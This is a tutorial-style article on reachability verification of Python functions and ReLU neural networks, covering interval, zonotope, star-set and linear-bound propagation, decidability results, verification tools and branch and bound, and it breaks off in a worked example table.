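# Reachability verification of Python programs and neural networks, compared with property-based testing and SMT solving

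## What it means for a program to reach an unsafe output

Reachability verification is a kind of formal verification, which tries to prove facts about software instead of testing for them. It checks whether any permitted input can lead a program to an output that its designers have ruled out. Often what they rule out is a state of the machine rather than an output. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a concurrent program that must never deadlock, meaning that each part waits for another and none can proceed. Neural networks are programs too, as Albarghouthi points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), and researchers have spent the past decade adapting older verification techniques to them.

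Three common methods check whether a program can reach an unsafe output. Set propagation runs the program on the whole set of inputs at once and computes a set that contains every output the program could produce. SMT solving translates the question into a logical formula and uses a solver, a program that tries either to find values that make the formula true or to prove that none exist. Property-based testing, available in Python through the Hypothesis library, runs the code on many generated inputs and checks each result against a stated rule.

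### The question and its negation

Treat the program as a function f that takes an input x, usually several numbers at once, and returns f(x). The input set X holds the inputs that the question covers, most often everything between a lower and an upper limit for each number. The unsafe set U holds the outputs that must never occur. The reachability question is then:

> Is there an x in X with f(x) in U?

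and its negation is the claim that an engineer would like to prove:

> For every x in X, f(x) is outside U.

Either some allowed input leads to an unsafe output, or none does. Researchers express this same question in different ways. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) specifies the allowed outputs instead of the forbidden ones, while Albarghouthi writes a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output.

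One much-studied network advises an aircraft on how to avoid another aircraft. It scores each possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. Under one of the rules that Albarghouthi quotes, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500 whenever the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, and the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second. X is the set of all situations that meet these conditions, and U is every output in which the score for doing nothing is 1,500 or more. For an image classifier, X might be every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most some small amount per pixel, and U every output in which the label changes. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, point out that this familiar robustness check is exactly a reachability question.

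A single input in X is enough to show that the program f can reach an unsafe output, if running f on it gives a result in the unsafe set U. Such an input is a counterexample to the claim that f never reaches U from X. Proving that claim requires accounting for every input in X, and each run of the program accounts for only one.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered testing a hardware multiplier at his university on every possible input. It multiplied two 27-bit integers, so there were 2^54 possible multiplications. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none, so long as the tester treats the mechanism as a black box.

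Dijkstra's multiplier had a finite number of cases, but if X is a continuous range of real numbers, there are infinitely many untested inputs between any two tested ones. No finite sample of f's outputs can rule out a failure at one of those inputs. Knowledge of how f works inside can. Dijkstra recommended using that knowledge, and both set propagation and SMT solving do so.

### What a neural network computes

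Each neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products, and adds a fixed number called the bias. Many networks then apply the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Albarghouthi's smallest example computes max(0, 2x + 1). For x = 3 it gives 7, and for x = −2 it gives 0 because 2x + 1 is −3.

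Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's results as its inputs. If **z** is the list of inputs, W the table of weights and **b** the list of biases, the layer computes ReLU(W**z** + **b**), with ReLU applied to each entry separately. Training chooses the weights, which then stay fixed, so the trained network is an ordinary function from numbers to numbers.

That function is always made of flat pieces. The output changes linearly with the input until a neuron switches between its zero side and its positive side, at which point the slope changes but the output does not jump. Many functions can be written this way. For example, the larger of two numbers x and y is ReLU(x − y) + y. Liu and colleagues use this identity to build networks that contain a maximum operation.

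### A function that is both a program and a network

The running example is a function of two numbers, each between 0 and 1000. As Python code on integers it has three lines:

```python
def gap(x, y):
    a, b = x - y, y - x
    return max(a, 0) + max(b, 0)
```

The neural network version computes on real numbers and has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output. The first neuron has weights 1 and −1, so it computes ReLU(x − y). The second has weights −1 and 1, so it computes ReLU(y − x). The output adds the two results with weight 1 each, and all biases are zero. For x = 300 and y = 800, the weighted sums are −500 and 500, the ReLUs turn them into 0 and 500, and the output is 500.

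Both versions compute the distance between x and y. If x is at least y, the first term is x − y and the second is zero; otherwise, the first is zero and the second is y − x. With both inputs between 0 and 1000, the distance is at most 1000, which it reaches when one input is 0 and the other is 1000.

In this example, every output above 1200 is unsafe. The reachable set is exactly the set of outputs that the function can produce from the input set. For the network, it is the interval from 0 to 1000, and for the Python function, it is the whole numbers from 0 to 1000. Neither set contains an unsafe output, so the function is safe in both forms. Two cases were enough to cover all the inputs, including the infinitely many real ones, because the argument used the formula rather than a list of results.

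A second version of the code has a bug:

```python
def gap_buggy(x, y):
    if x * y == 395497:
        return 5000
    return gap(x, y)
```

The number 395,497 is 617 × 641, and both factors are prime. Its only other factorisation into two positive whole numbers is 1 × 395,497, which is far outside the input limits. So the bug appears only when x and y are 617 and 641, in either order, which is 2 of the 1,002,001 possible input pairs. The correct output for both is 24. The neighbouring outputs show no sign of the bug; for example, 617 and 640 correctly give 23. This version exists only as a Python function. Its output jumps to 5000 at isolated points of the integer grid, and its condition multiplies the two inputs together, whereas a ReLU network adds up fixed multiples of its inputs and cannot jump.

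The example is artificial, but bugs this narrow do occur. A 2026 course at the University of Washington uses an SMT-based tool to find one in an absolute-value function on 32-bit integers. The function returns −x for negative x and x otherwise. It fails only on the smallest 32-bit integer, −2,147,483,648, out of about four billion possible inputs. That number has no positive 32-bit counterpart, so negating it overflows back to the same negative number.

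### Three verdicts

A verifier is a program that takes f, X and U and returns a verdict. "Safe" means that no counterexample exists. "Unsafe" means that one does, and a good verifier prints it so that anyone can check it by running f. "Unknown" means that the verifier could not decide. SMT solvers use "unsatisfiable" for "safe" and "satisfiable" for "unsafe", which confuses newcomers. The solver looks for a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that none exists and the property holds, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. A "satisfiable" answer comes with a counterexample.

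A verifier is sound if it never answers "safe" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers "safe" or "unsafe" and never "unknown". Neither quality is worth much alone. A program that prints "unknown" whatever it receives is perfectly sound, and a program that always prints "safe" never says "unknown". (Authors of bug-finding tools sometimes use "sound" the other way round, for a tool whose every reported bug is real.)

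Verifiers often return "unknown" because exact reachable sets take a lot of computation. Many verifiers instead compute an enclosure, a set that contains the reachable set and may be larger. If the enclosure does not overlap the unsafe set, no reachable output is unsafe, and the verifier can return "safe". If the two sets overlap, the overlap may contain reachable outputs, or it may contain only unreachable points that the enclosure includes, in which case a reported violation is a false alarm. Liu and colleagues let a solver report a violation when the sets overlap, but they classify that solver as incomplete because the violation may not be real. "Unknown" is the more careful verdict. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that verifiers that can handle large networks tend to keep soundness and give up completeness.

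Some methods look only for counterexamples. Manganaris and colleagues call this falsification and class its guarantees as weaker than those of verification. Property-based testing is a form of falsification. It can return "unsafe" when it finds a counterexample, but if it finds none, the result should be "unknown" unless it has tried every input.

### Why no method works for every program

No verifier can be sound and complete for all programs, because of the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm does this for every case. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives the short version of the proof. If a program H always gave the right answer, we could write a program G that takes a program as its input and uses H to find out whether that program halts when run on its own text.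 G would then do the opposite, looping forever if H returns "halts" and stopping if H returns "runs forever". When G is run on its own text, either answer from H is therefore wrong.

Deciding reachability in general is at least as hard as solving the halting problem. For any program, one can write a function that runs the program and then returns 5000. The function reaches an output above 1200 exactly when the program halts, so a verifier that could answer every reachability question could also solve the halting problem.

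In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) described a program by the set of values it produces over all its inputs, which is its reachable set when the input is unrestricted. He proved what is now called Rice's theorem, that no general method can decide from a program whether its set has a given property, such as "contains a number above 1200", if some of these sets have the property and others lack it. He added that special methods will exist for particular functions, and much of practical verification relies on such methods.

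A loop that never ends can be easy to recognise, because a deterministic program that returns to an earlier state, with no new input, will repeat itself forever. On 31 December 2008 every Zune 30GB media player froze for a day. According to the University of Washington course, the fault was in a loop meant to subtract a year's worth of days while more than 365 remained. On day 366 of a leap year the loop ran, but the code inside it subtracted only if there were more than 366 days, so nothing changed and the loop started over from an identical state.

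The obstacle disappears in principle if X is finite and every run stops within a fixed number of steps, because one can then run f on every input and check each output. For `gap`, this takes 1,002,001 runs, about a second on a laptop, and the result is a proof. The method does not scale, because two 64-bit integers already allow 2^128 combinations, which would take around 10^22 years at a billion runs per second. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* shows, by a variant of the halting argument, that no general method can tell whether a program stops within n steps substantially faster than by running it for n steps. This result concerns the worst case, so it leaves plenty of room for faster methods on the programs people actually write.

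Whether a ReLU network over real inputs can reach an unsafe output is decidable, even though X is infinite. An ordinary network has no open-ended loops, so it always finishes running. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) explains why the infinite set of inputs is not an obstacle. Each neuron can be written as a short condition: either its weighted sum is positive and it outputs that sum, or the sum is zero or less and it outputs zero. Joining these conditions gives a formula that contains only addition, multiplication by constants and comparisons of real numbers, and algorithms exist for deciding such formulas. The running example has two neurons, so there are at most four combinations of "positive" and "zero" to check, each a set of linear inequalities.

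Each neuron in a ReLU network is either active or inactive, so n neurons can have up to 2^n combinations of states. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm exists only if P equals NP, which is unknown. Bournez and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with only four neurons per layer.

They also show that such a network can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if its output is repeatedly fed back in as its next input. The network stores the machine's tape in the digits of its numbers. If the number of rounds is unlimited, the reachability question is again undecidable. With a limit it is decidable, and its difficulty depends on how large the limit may be. If the number of rounds can grow only in proportion to the length of the problem's description, the question remains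 NP-complete. If a few digits can allow an enormous number of rounds, it becomes NEXP-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

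## Computing a set that contains every possible output

Set propagation replaces each operation in a program with one that takes a set of values and returns a set containing every result the original operation could give for them. In the running example, it starts from all the permitted values of x and y, then subtracts, applies ReLU and adds. The set returned by the last operation is the enclosure.

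Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the general theory, called abstract interpretation, for ordinary programs in 1977. According to Albarghouthi, its simplest form was first applied to neural networks in 2018. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) explains that networks needed new kinds of set because they typically have no loops but a great many nonlinear operations. The sets that suit ordinary code handle these operations poorly.

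### Why an enclosure misses nothing

We can write the program as a chain of operations f₁, f₂, …, fₖ. Suppose each operation fᵢ has a set version Fᵢ such that, for any set S, Fᵢ(S) contains fᵢ(s) for every s in S. Starting from S₀ = X, we compute S₁ = F₁(S₀), S₂ = F₂(S₁) and so on up to Sₖ.

Suppose the program runs on any x in X. The starting value lies in S₀. If the value after some step lies in that step's set, the next value lies in the next set, because the set version of an operation includes every result the operation can produce from values in the current set. So the final value, f(x), lies in Sₖ. This holds for every x in X, so Sₖ contains the whole reachable set.

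The proof requires only that each operation leave out no possible result. A designer can therefore choose almost any shape of set, check each operation separately and chain the operations in any order. Sets that are too large make the verifier less useful but never unsound. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses the same induction for controllers that run over many time steps, where each step's output set becomes the next step's input set.

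Sampling does not guarantee that the computed set contains every possible output. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SobolBox, a tool that runs a network on well-spread sample inputs. It then searches near the best samples for the largest and smallest outputs and treats these as the limits of the output. The true limits may lie further out, so SobolBox's developer calls its "safe" verdicts unsound.

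### Intervals

The simplest set is an interval, which records a lower and an upper limit for each number. A ReLU network needs three rules:

- **Addition:** [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d].
- **Multiplication by a constant k:** k × [a, b] = [ka, kb] if k is zero or positive, and [kb, ka] if k is negative.
- **ReLU:** ReLU([a, b]) = [max(a, 0), max(b, 0)].

Each rule is sound. If v is at least a and w is at least c, then v + w is at least a + c, and the same reasoning applies to the upper limits. Multiplying by a negative constant reverses the order of the limits. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its smallest and largest outputs occur at the interval's endpoints. We don't need a separate rule for subtraction, since x − y is x + (−1)y.

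The rules take only a few lines of Python, and the network version of the running example takes three more:

```python
def add(p, q):
    return (p[0] + q[0], p[1] + q[1])

def scale(k, p):
    return (min(k*p[0], k*p[1]), max(k*p[0], k*p[1]))

def relu(p):
    return (max(p[0], 0), max(p[1], 0))

x = y = (0, 1000)
a = relu(add(x, scale(-1, y)))   # (0, 1000)
b = relu(add(y, scale(-1, x)))   # (0, 1000)
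add(a, b)                        # (0, 2000)
```

Both x − y and y − x range from −1000 to 1000, and ReLU narrows each range to 0 to 1000. Adding the two ranges gives 0 to 2000, which overlaps the unsafe outputs above 1200 and so raises a false alarm.

The intervals for the two neurons are both exact. The first neuron reaches 1000 when x is 1000 and y is 0, and the second reaches 1000 when x is 0 and y is 1000. The error enters at the final addition, because interval addition allows any value of one neuron to occur with any value of the other. Both neurons depend on the same x and y, and whenever one is positive the other is zero, but the intervals don't record this relationship.

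Lost dependencies of this kind are the main weakness of interval arithmetic. In an example from *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024), x lies between −1 and 1, and the rules put x − x between −2 and 2, although it is always 0. The result can also depend on how a programmer writes a formula. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023), which presents an interval library for Python, compares (x + 1)² with x² + 2x + 1 for x from −1 to 1. The expressions are equal, but the first gives the exact range, 0 to 4, and the second gives −1 to 4, because x appears in it twice. If the running example used `abs(x - y)`, an interval rule for absolute values would give exactly 0 to 1000.

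Intervals remain popular because they take little computation. Lemesle and colleagues estimate that they require about two ordinary operations for each operation in the network, one for the lower limit and one for the upper. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) notes that ReluVal, an early verifier, relied on interval arithmetic to bound a network's outputs. Most current tools combine intervals with a method that tracks dependencies.

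### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a set with a centre **c** and a list of generators **g**₁, …, **g**ₘ, each of which is a list of numbers as long as the centre. It contains every point

> **c** + e₁**g**₁ + … + eₘ**g**ₘ

in which each coefficient e lies between −1 and 1. The coefficients vary independently of one another, but several coordinates of the point can depend on the same coefficient, and this is how a zonotope records dependencies. The points (2 + e₁, 2 + e₁), for example, form a line on which the two coordinates are always equal. The smallest pair of intervals that covers this line is a whole square. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, picture a zonotope as the shadow of a cube that has one dimension for each coefficient.

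In the running example, x = 500 + 500e₁ and y = 500 + 500e₂, where e₁ and e₂ each range from −1 to 1. These expressions cover every permitted pair of inputs.

A layer's weighted sums transform a zonotope exactly. Multiplying by the weights W and adding the biases **b** turns the centre into W**c** + **b** and each generator **g** into W**g**, and the coefficients stay as they were. To find the range of one coordinate, add up the sizes of its generator entries, ignoring signs, and go that far either side of the centre. Here the weighted sums are

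> x − y = 500e₁ − 500e₂
>
> y − x = −500e₁ + 500e₂

Both range from −1000 to 1000, as they did with intervals, but now the formulas show that one is the negative of the other.

ReLU needs more care. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, ReLU returns z unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it returns 0. Neither case loses anything. If l is below 0 and u above it, the neuron is undecided, and no single zonotope can follow the bend in the ReLU curve. The usual remedy, which Albarghouthi derives, is to trap the curve between two parallel lines with slope

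> λ = u/(u − l)

The upper line, λz − λl, joins the two ends of the curve, (l, 0) and (u, u), and the curve sags below it. The lower line, λz, touches the curve at zero and stays below it elsewhere, because λ is between 0 and 1. The vertical distance between the lines is −λl, which is positive because l is negative. So for every z between l and u there is some coefficient e between −1 and 1 for which

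> ReLU(z) = λz − λl/2 + (−λl/2)e

The verifier multiplies the old zonotope by λ, shifts it up by −λl/2 and adds a new generator of the same size. The new generator's coefficient stands for the unknown error between the true curve and the middle of the band.

In the running example l is −1000 and u is 1000 for both neurons, so λ is 1/2 and −λl/2 is 250. Each neuron contributes 250 plus 250 times a new coefficient, plus or minus half of x − y:

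> ReLU(x − y) = 250 + 250e₃ + 250e₁ − 250e₂
>
> ReLU(y − x) = 250 + 250e₄ − 250e₁ + 250e₂

When the output neuron adds them, the terms in e₁ and e₂ cancel:

> output = 500 + 250e₃ + 250e₄

This ranges from 0 to 1000, which is exactly the reachable set. It contains nothing above 1200, so the verifier can return "safe".

The zonotope gives looser bounds than the interval for each individual neuron. It puts ReLU(x − y) between −500 and 1000, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. The zonotope's advantage comes entirely from the terms that cancel in the sum. Albarghouthi treats the two enclosures of a ReLU as incomparable because the zonotope's band has a smaller area than the interval's box but includes negative values that the box excludes.

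The answer is also exact partly because the range of x − y is symmetric around zero. If y could go only up to 500, x − y would range from −500 to 1000, so the two neurons would have different slopes and the terms would cancel only in part. The zonotope would give about −167 to 1000, and intervals would give 0 to 1500. Every actual output lies in both ranges, so it lies in their overlap, 0 to 1000, which is again exact. PyRAT, the tool that Lemesle and colleagues built, always propagates intervals alongside its zonotopes and intersects the results.

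Zonotopes also help with the many properties that compare two outputs. Lemesle and colleagues consider the outputs 3e₀ + 2e₁ − 2 and e₀ + 2e₁ and ask whether the first can exceed the second. The outputs' ranges, −7 to 3 and −3 to 3, overlap, so comparing them doesn't settle the question. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives 2e₀ − 2, which is never positive, so the first output never exceeds the second. PyRAT exploits such cancellations by appending to the network a layer that computes the difference.

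The list of generators grows during the analysis because every undecided ReLU adds one (*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, 2026). Each operation takes time at least proportional to the number of generators times the number of coordinates, which slows the analysis of large networks. PyRAT can merge generators to keep the list short. The merged zonotope still contains every possible value, but it is larger.

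### Star sets

A star set has a centre and generators like a zonotope, but its coefficients can be constrained by any list of linear inequalities. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) writes these inequalities as Pα ≤ q, where α is the list of coefficients, P is a table of numbers and q is a list of limits. A zonotope is the special case in which the only constraint is that each coefficient lies between −1 and 1. Weighted sums change only the centre and generators, not the inequalities, so they are as easy to compute as for zonotopes.

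The extra inequalities let the verifier handle ReLU without approximation. At an undecided neuron, the verifier splits the star in two. One copy gets the added inequality "this weighted sum is at least 0" and keeps the sum as the neuron's output. The other gets "this weighted sum is at most 0" and sets the output to 0. The union of the final stars is exactly the reachable set.

In the running example, splitting at the first neuron produces one star with x ≥ y and another with x ≤ y. The second neuron's sum, y − x, has a known sign in each star, so that neuron needs no split, and the result is two stars instead of the four that two undecided neurons could have produced. The output is x − y in the first star and y − x in the second, and it ranges from 0 to 1000 in both.

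An exact star set also shows which inputs lead to which outputs. If outputs above 900 were unsafe, adding the condition that the output is above 900 to the star with x ≥ y would leave exactly the inputs with x − y above 900. Ladner and colleagues report that the tool NNV can construct the complete set of counterexample inputs this way.

The number of stars may double at every undecided neuron, so the exact method has a cost that is exponential in their number. The approximate method keeps a single star. It introduces a new coefficient for each undecided ReLU's output r and confines it to a triangle:

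> r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ λ(z − l)

Albarghouthi shows that this triangle is the tightest convex (dent-free) enclosure of a single ReLU. It has half the area of the zonotope's band, but to find the range of a coordinate, the verifier now has to solve a linear program, maximising a linear expression under linear inequalities, instead of adding up generator entries. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes a third, relaxed version in NNV, which allows a looser set by an amount the user chooses. All three versions are sound, but only the exact one is complete.

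*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that, in tests of early tools on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the exact star method was on average almost 19 times faster than Reluplex, a pioneering SMT-based verifier, and over 70 times faster than an exact method that stored general polyhedra. The approximate star method was about 118 times faster than Reluplex. The first paper on the tool, *NNV* (2020), attributes the advantage over polyhedra to how easy it is to pass stars through weighted sums and add constraints to them.

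### Working backwards from the output

Linear bound propagation works backwards from the output, instead of carrying a set forwards through the network, until it has one linear formula in the inputs that is never above the output and another that is never below it. Methods of this kind are usually called CROWN or DeepPoly, after two closely related examples.

An undecided ReLU with input z again lies between two lines, but they no longer have to be parallel. The upper line is still λ(z − l), while the lower one may be αz for any α between 0 and 1. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the version called α-CROWN in three steps. The verifier first computes a lower and an upper limit for each weighted sum in a layer, using the bounds it already has for earlier layers. It then replaces each ReLU with a linear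 bound. Finally, it substitutes the formula for the weighted sums into that bound, which gives a bound in terms of the previous layer. Repeating this gives a bound in terms of the inputs, whose limits are known.

For the running example, write d for x − y. The upper lines are

> ReLU(d) ≤ (d + 1000)/2
>
> ReLU(−d) ≤ (−d + 1000)/2

and they add up to 1000, because d cancels. The lower lines are α₁d for the first neuron and −α₂d for the second, so the output is at least (α₁ − α₂)d. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 the lower bound is d, which could be as low as −1000. With equal slopes it is 0. Every choice of slopes is sound, so α-CROWN can search for the choice that gives the best bound, and here it would arrive at 0 to 1000. The freedom to choose slopes also helps in the lopsided case in which y stops at 500. There the zonotope's lower limit was about −167, whereas equal slopes still give exactly 0.

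Working backwards gives tighter bounds because the verifier combines terms before substituting numbers. Interval arithmetic reduced each neuron to a range from 0 to 1000 and then added the ranges. The backward pass added the coefficients of d from both neurons, which cancelled, and only then used the limits on x and y. To check whether one output stays below 1200, the verifier can also compute just that output's upper bound and choose slopes that tighten it.

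The hidden neurons add computation, because every ReLU bound depends on limits l and u for its neuron, and the verifier gets those limits by a backward pass from that neuron. These passes consist of matrix operations, so graphics processors can run many at once. Ladner and colleagues report that the software library behind α,β-CROWN, the best-known tool of this family, handles convolutional networks, recurrent networks and Transformers, along with many activation functions besides ReLU.

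### Cost, tightness and recent improvements

| Representation | What the verifier stores | Undecided ReLU | How it finds a range | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | two limits per value | box from 0 to u | reads it off | 0 to 2000 |
| Zonotope | centre and generators | band between parallel lines | adds up generator sizes | 0 to 1000 |
| Approximate star | one star with inequalities | triangle | solves a linear program | 0 to 1000 |
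| Exact star | possibly very many stars | one star for each side | solves linear programs for each star | 0 to 1000 |
| Linear bounds | a lower and an upper line per neuron | two lines with adjustable slope | substitutes back to the inputs | 0 to 1000 |

Singh and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between computation and precision. The running example is too small to show differences between the last four rows, which appear in deeper networks. An undecided neuron in one layer widens the limits in the next, which leaves more neurons undecided there, so the errors build up.

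Even the triangle is imprecise, because it encloses each neuron separately. In the running example, ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x) always equals x − y, so subtracting x − y must give 0. The zonotope formulas instead give 250e₃ − 250e₄, which ranges from −500 to 500, and separate triangles give the same range. The errors e₃ and e₄ are always equal, but the formulas let them vary independently because each describes the error at a different neuron. Some verifiers add bounds that cover several neurons jointly. Computing these for the whole network is slow, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes a heuristic that picks a small subset of the neurons and computes joint bounds only for them.

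A verifier can also save effort by representing only some of the neurons exactly. A hybrid zonotope has extra coefficients that can only be −1 or 1, so a single formula can represent both sides of a ReLU. This postpones the exponential work until the verifier checks the result. With m such coefficients, the set is a union of up to 2ᵐ simpler sets, which a solver must then search. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) sets a fixed limit on the number of these coefficients, so the user can trade accuracy for speed. It ranks the undecided neurons across all layers by the area of their triangles to decide which ones to relax.

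Chiu and colleagues address a different source of error, the box in which α-CROWN encloses a layer's weighted sums before it draws its lines. The box has separate limits for each sum. If the true set is a ball in n dimensions, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times as far for a small colour image with 3,072 numbers. This matters when the input set consists of all images within some straight-line distance of a photograph, because that set is a ball. The new method keeps the shape that the weights produce, usually a tilted ellipsoid, and adjusts its lines to fit. Chiu and colleagues tested it on five image classifiers and measured verified accuracy, the share of test images that a network provably continues to classify correctly under every permitted change. Verified accuracy rose by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods. These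 gains are for ball-shaped input sets, and Chiu and colleagues consider existing bound propagation already highly effective when each pixel varies independently.

For smooth activation functions, sets with curved boundaries can enclose the outputs much more tightly than sets with flat faces. A polynomial zonotope allows products and powers of its coefficients, so its boundary can curve. Most tools that use polynomials approximate each function with a Taylor series around the middle of its input range. Xie and Alanwar show that this can give very loose enclosures when the range is wide. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) with x from −1 to 1, a degree-10 Taylor enclosure was 3 × 10⁷ times wider than the true range. Chebyshev polynomials, which fit a function over the whole range instead of at one point, gave an enclosure only 1.3 times too wide at the same degree. In their experiments, using Chebyshev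 polynomials changed some safety verdicts from "unknown" to "proven". The choice of approximation makes no difference for operations that are already polynomial.

Koller and colleagues tighten the enclosure by shrinking the input set. Because the output zonotope shares coefficients with the input zonotope, a condition on the output is also a condition on the inputs. In their example, the first output of a small network is 1 + e₁/2 − e₂/2 and is unsafe at 1.5 or above. Only the eighth of the input square where e₁ − e₂ ≥ 1 can produce such an output. The verifier discards the rest as safe, propagates what remains, and repeats.

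The practical benefit of a tighter set depends on the question. Tumlin and colleagues tested a star set that covers small errors in a network's weights, such as those caused by storing them with fewer digits. With errors of 0.2% in one layer of a digit classifier, they proved that 69 of 100 test images kept their correct label, compared with 13 using an earlier method. Each method returned "unknown" for the rest because its enclosure was not tight enough to decide them.

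### What PyRAT, CORA, NNV and nnenum propagate

PyRAT (Python Reachability Assessment Tool) analyses neural networks rather than Python code; its name refers to the language it is written in. Developers at CEA, a French public research organisation, have been building it since 2019. PyRAT reads a trained network from a file, so it could check the network version of the running example but not the three-line function `gap`. It propagates intervals together with several kinds of zonotope. One of these, the constrained zonotope, adds the inequalities r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z for each undecided ReLU, which makes it similar to a star set. Instead of calling a linear-program solver, PyRAT improves its bounds iteratively. Each step gives a valid bound, so it can stop at any time.

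CORA comes from the Technical University of Munich and runs in MATLAB. For neural networks, it propagates large batches of zonotopes on a graphics processor and shrinks the input set using the method of Koller and colleagues. It also analyses physical systems that a network controls, such as a car that must keep its distance. It can use polynomial zonotopes for nonlinear dynamics.

NNV, a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University, is built around star sets. Its developers told the organisers of the 2026 competition that it first tests the network on a fixed number of sample inputs to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a relaxed star, then a tighter approximate star, and finally the exact method where feasible. For networks too large for any of these, it has a sampling mode that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. The same group has written a Python successor, n2v.

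Researchers at Stony Brook University develop nnenum, which is written in Python and also propagates star sets. It combines several levels of approximation with exact analysis, so it can settle easy cases quickly and is still complete for ReLU networks.

### When the enclosure touches the unsafe set

Albarghouthi calls comparing an enclosure with the unsafe set a one-sided check. If the two overlap, the verdict is usually "unknown", which, as Xie and Alanwar write, "carries no information".

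The two Python functions from the running example show this. Interval analysis bounds the output of `gap` between 0 and 2000. For `gap_buggy`, it bounds the product x × y between 0 and 1,000,000. That range includes 395,497, so the analysis must allow for the faulty branch, and its enclosure includes 5000. Both enclosures intersect the unsafe set, but only `gap_buggy` is unsafe. The upper limit of an enclosure is also not an estimate of the worst real output. The output of `gap` never exceeds half its upper limit of 2000.

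If the whole enclosure lies inside the unsafe set, however, every permitted input is a counterexample. Suppose that x is between 900 and 1000, y is between 0 and 100, and outputs above 500 are unsafe. Interval arithmetic bounds the output between 800 and 1000, so any permitted input demonstrates the failure. PyRAT uses this test and returns one of the permitted inputs as its counterexample.

When the overlap is only partial, a verifier has to find an actual input and run the network on it. Koller and colleagues choose a candidate input by taking an extreme point of the output zonotope in the direction of the unsafe set, reading off its coefficients and computing the input with the same coefficients. This candidate is only a guess, because the coefficients for the ReLU errors need not match any real run.

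The running example shows how the guess can fail. Suppose that outputs above 900 are unsafe, so x = 1000 and y = 0 is a counterexample. The output zonotope is 500 + 250e₃ + 250e₄, which no longer contains e₁ or e₂, the coefficients that determine x and y. The method sets missing coefficients to zero, which gives the guess x = 500 and y = 500. The network's output there is 0, the safest value it can produce. The cancellation that made the enclosure exact also removed all information about which inputs produce large outputs, so the verifier must split the problem into smaller cases to find those inputs.

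## Splitting the problem until the answer is exact

When an enclosure overlaps the unsafe set and no counterexample turns up, a verifier can split the problem into smaller cases (branching) and enclose the outputs of each case separately (bounding). Researchers call this method branch and bound. Enclosures usually get tighter as the cases get smaller, so a question that a single enclosure leaves open may be easy to settle case by case.

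### The algorithm

Koller and colleagues write branch and bound as a loop over a queue of cases. The queue starts with a single case, the whole input set, and the verifier repeats these steps:

1. Take a case from the queue and enclose its outputs.
2. If the enclosure does not touch the unsafe set, the case is safe, so go on to the next one.
3. If it does, choose an input from the case and run the network on it. If the output is unsafe, return "unsafe" and print the input.
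4. Otherwise, split the case into smaller ones and add them to the queue.

If the queue empties, the verifier returns "safe". It drops a case only after proving it safe or replacing it with smaller cases that cover it, so an empty queue means every input has been proved safe. If time runs out first, the verifier returns "unknown".

The code below does this for the running example with plain intervals. It reuses `add`, `scale`, `relu` and `gap` from earlier, and tests the midpoint of each box as a possible counterexample.

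```python
def enclose(x, y):
    a = relu(add(x, scale(-1, y)))
    b = relu(add(y, scale(-1, x)))
    return add(a, b)

def verify(x, y, limit):
    queue = [(x, y)]
    while queue:
        x, y = queue.pop(0)
        if enclose(x, y)[1] <= limit:
            continue
        mx, my = sum(x) / 2, sum(y) / 2
        if gap(mx, my) > limit:
            return "unsafe", (mx, my)
        queue += [(p, q) for p in ((x[0], mx), (mx, x[1]))
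                         for q in ((y[0], my), (my, y[1]))]
    return "safe"
```

With a limit of 1200, the first enclosure is 0 to 2000, as before, and the output at the midpoint is 0. The verifier therefore cuts the input square into four:

| x | y | ReLU(x − y) | ReLU(y − x) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 500 | 0 to 500 | 0 to 500 | 0 to 500 | 0 to 1000 |
| 500 to 1000 | 0 to 500 | 0 to 1000 | 0 | 0 to 1000 |
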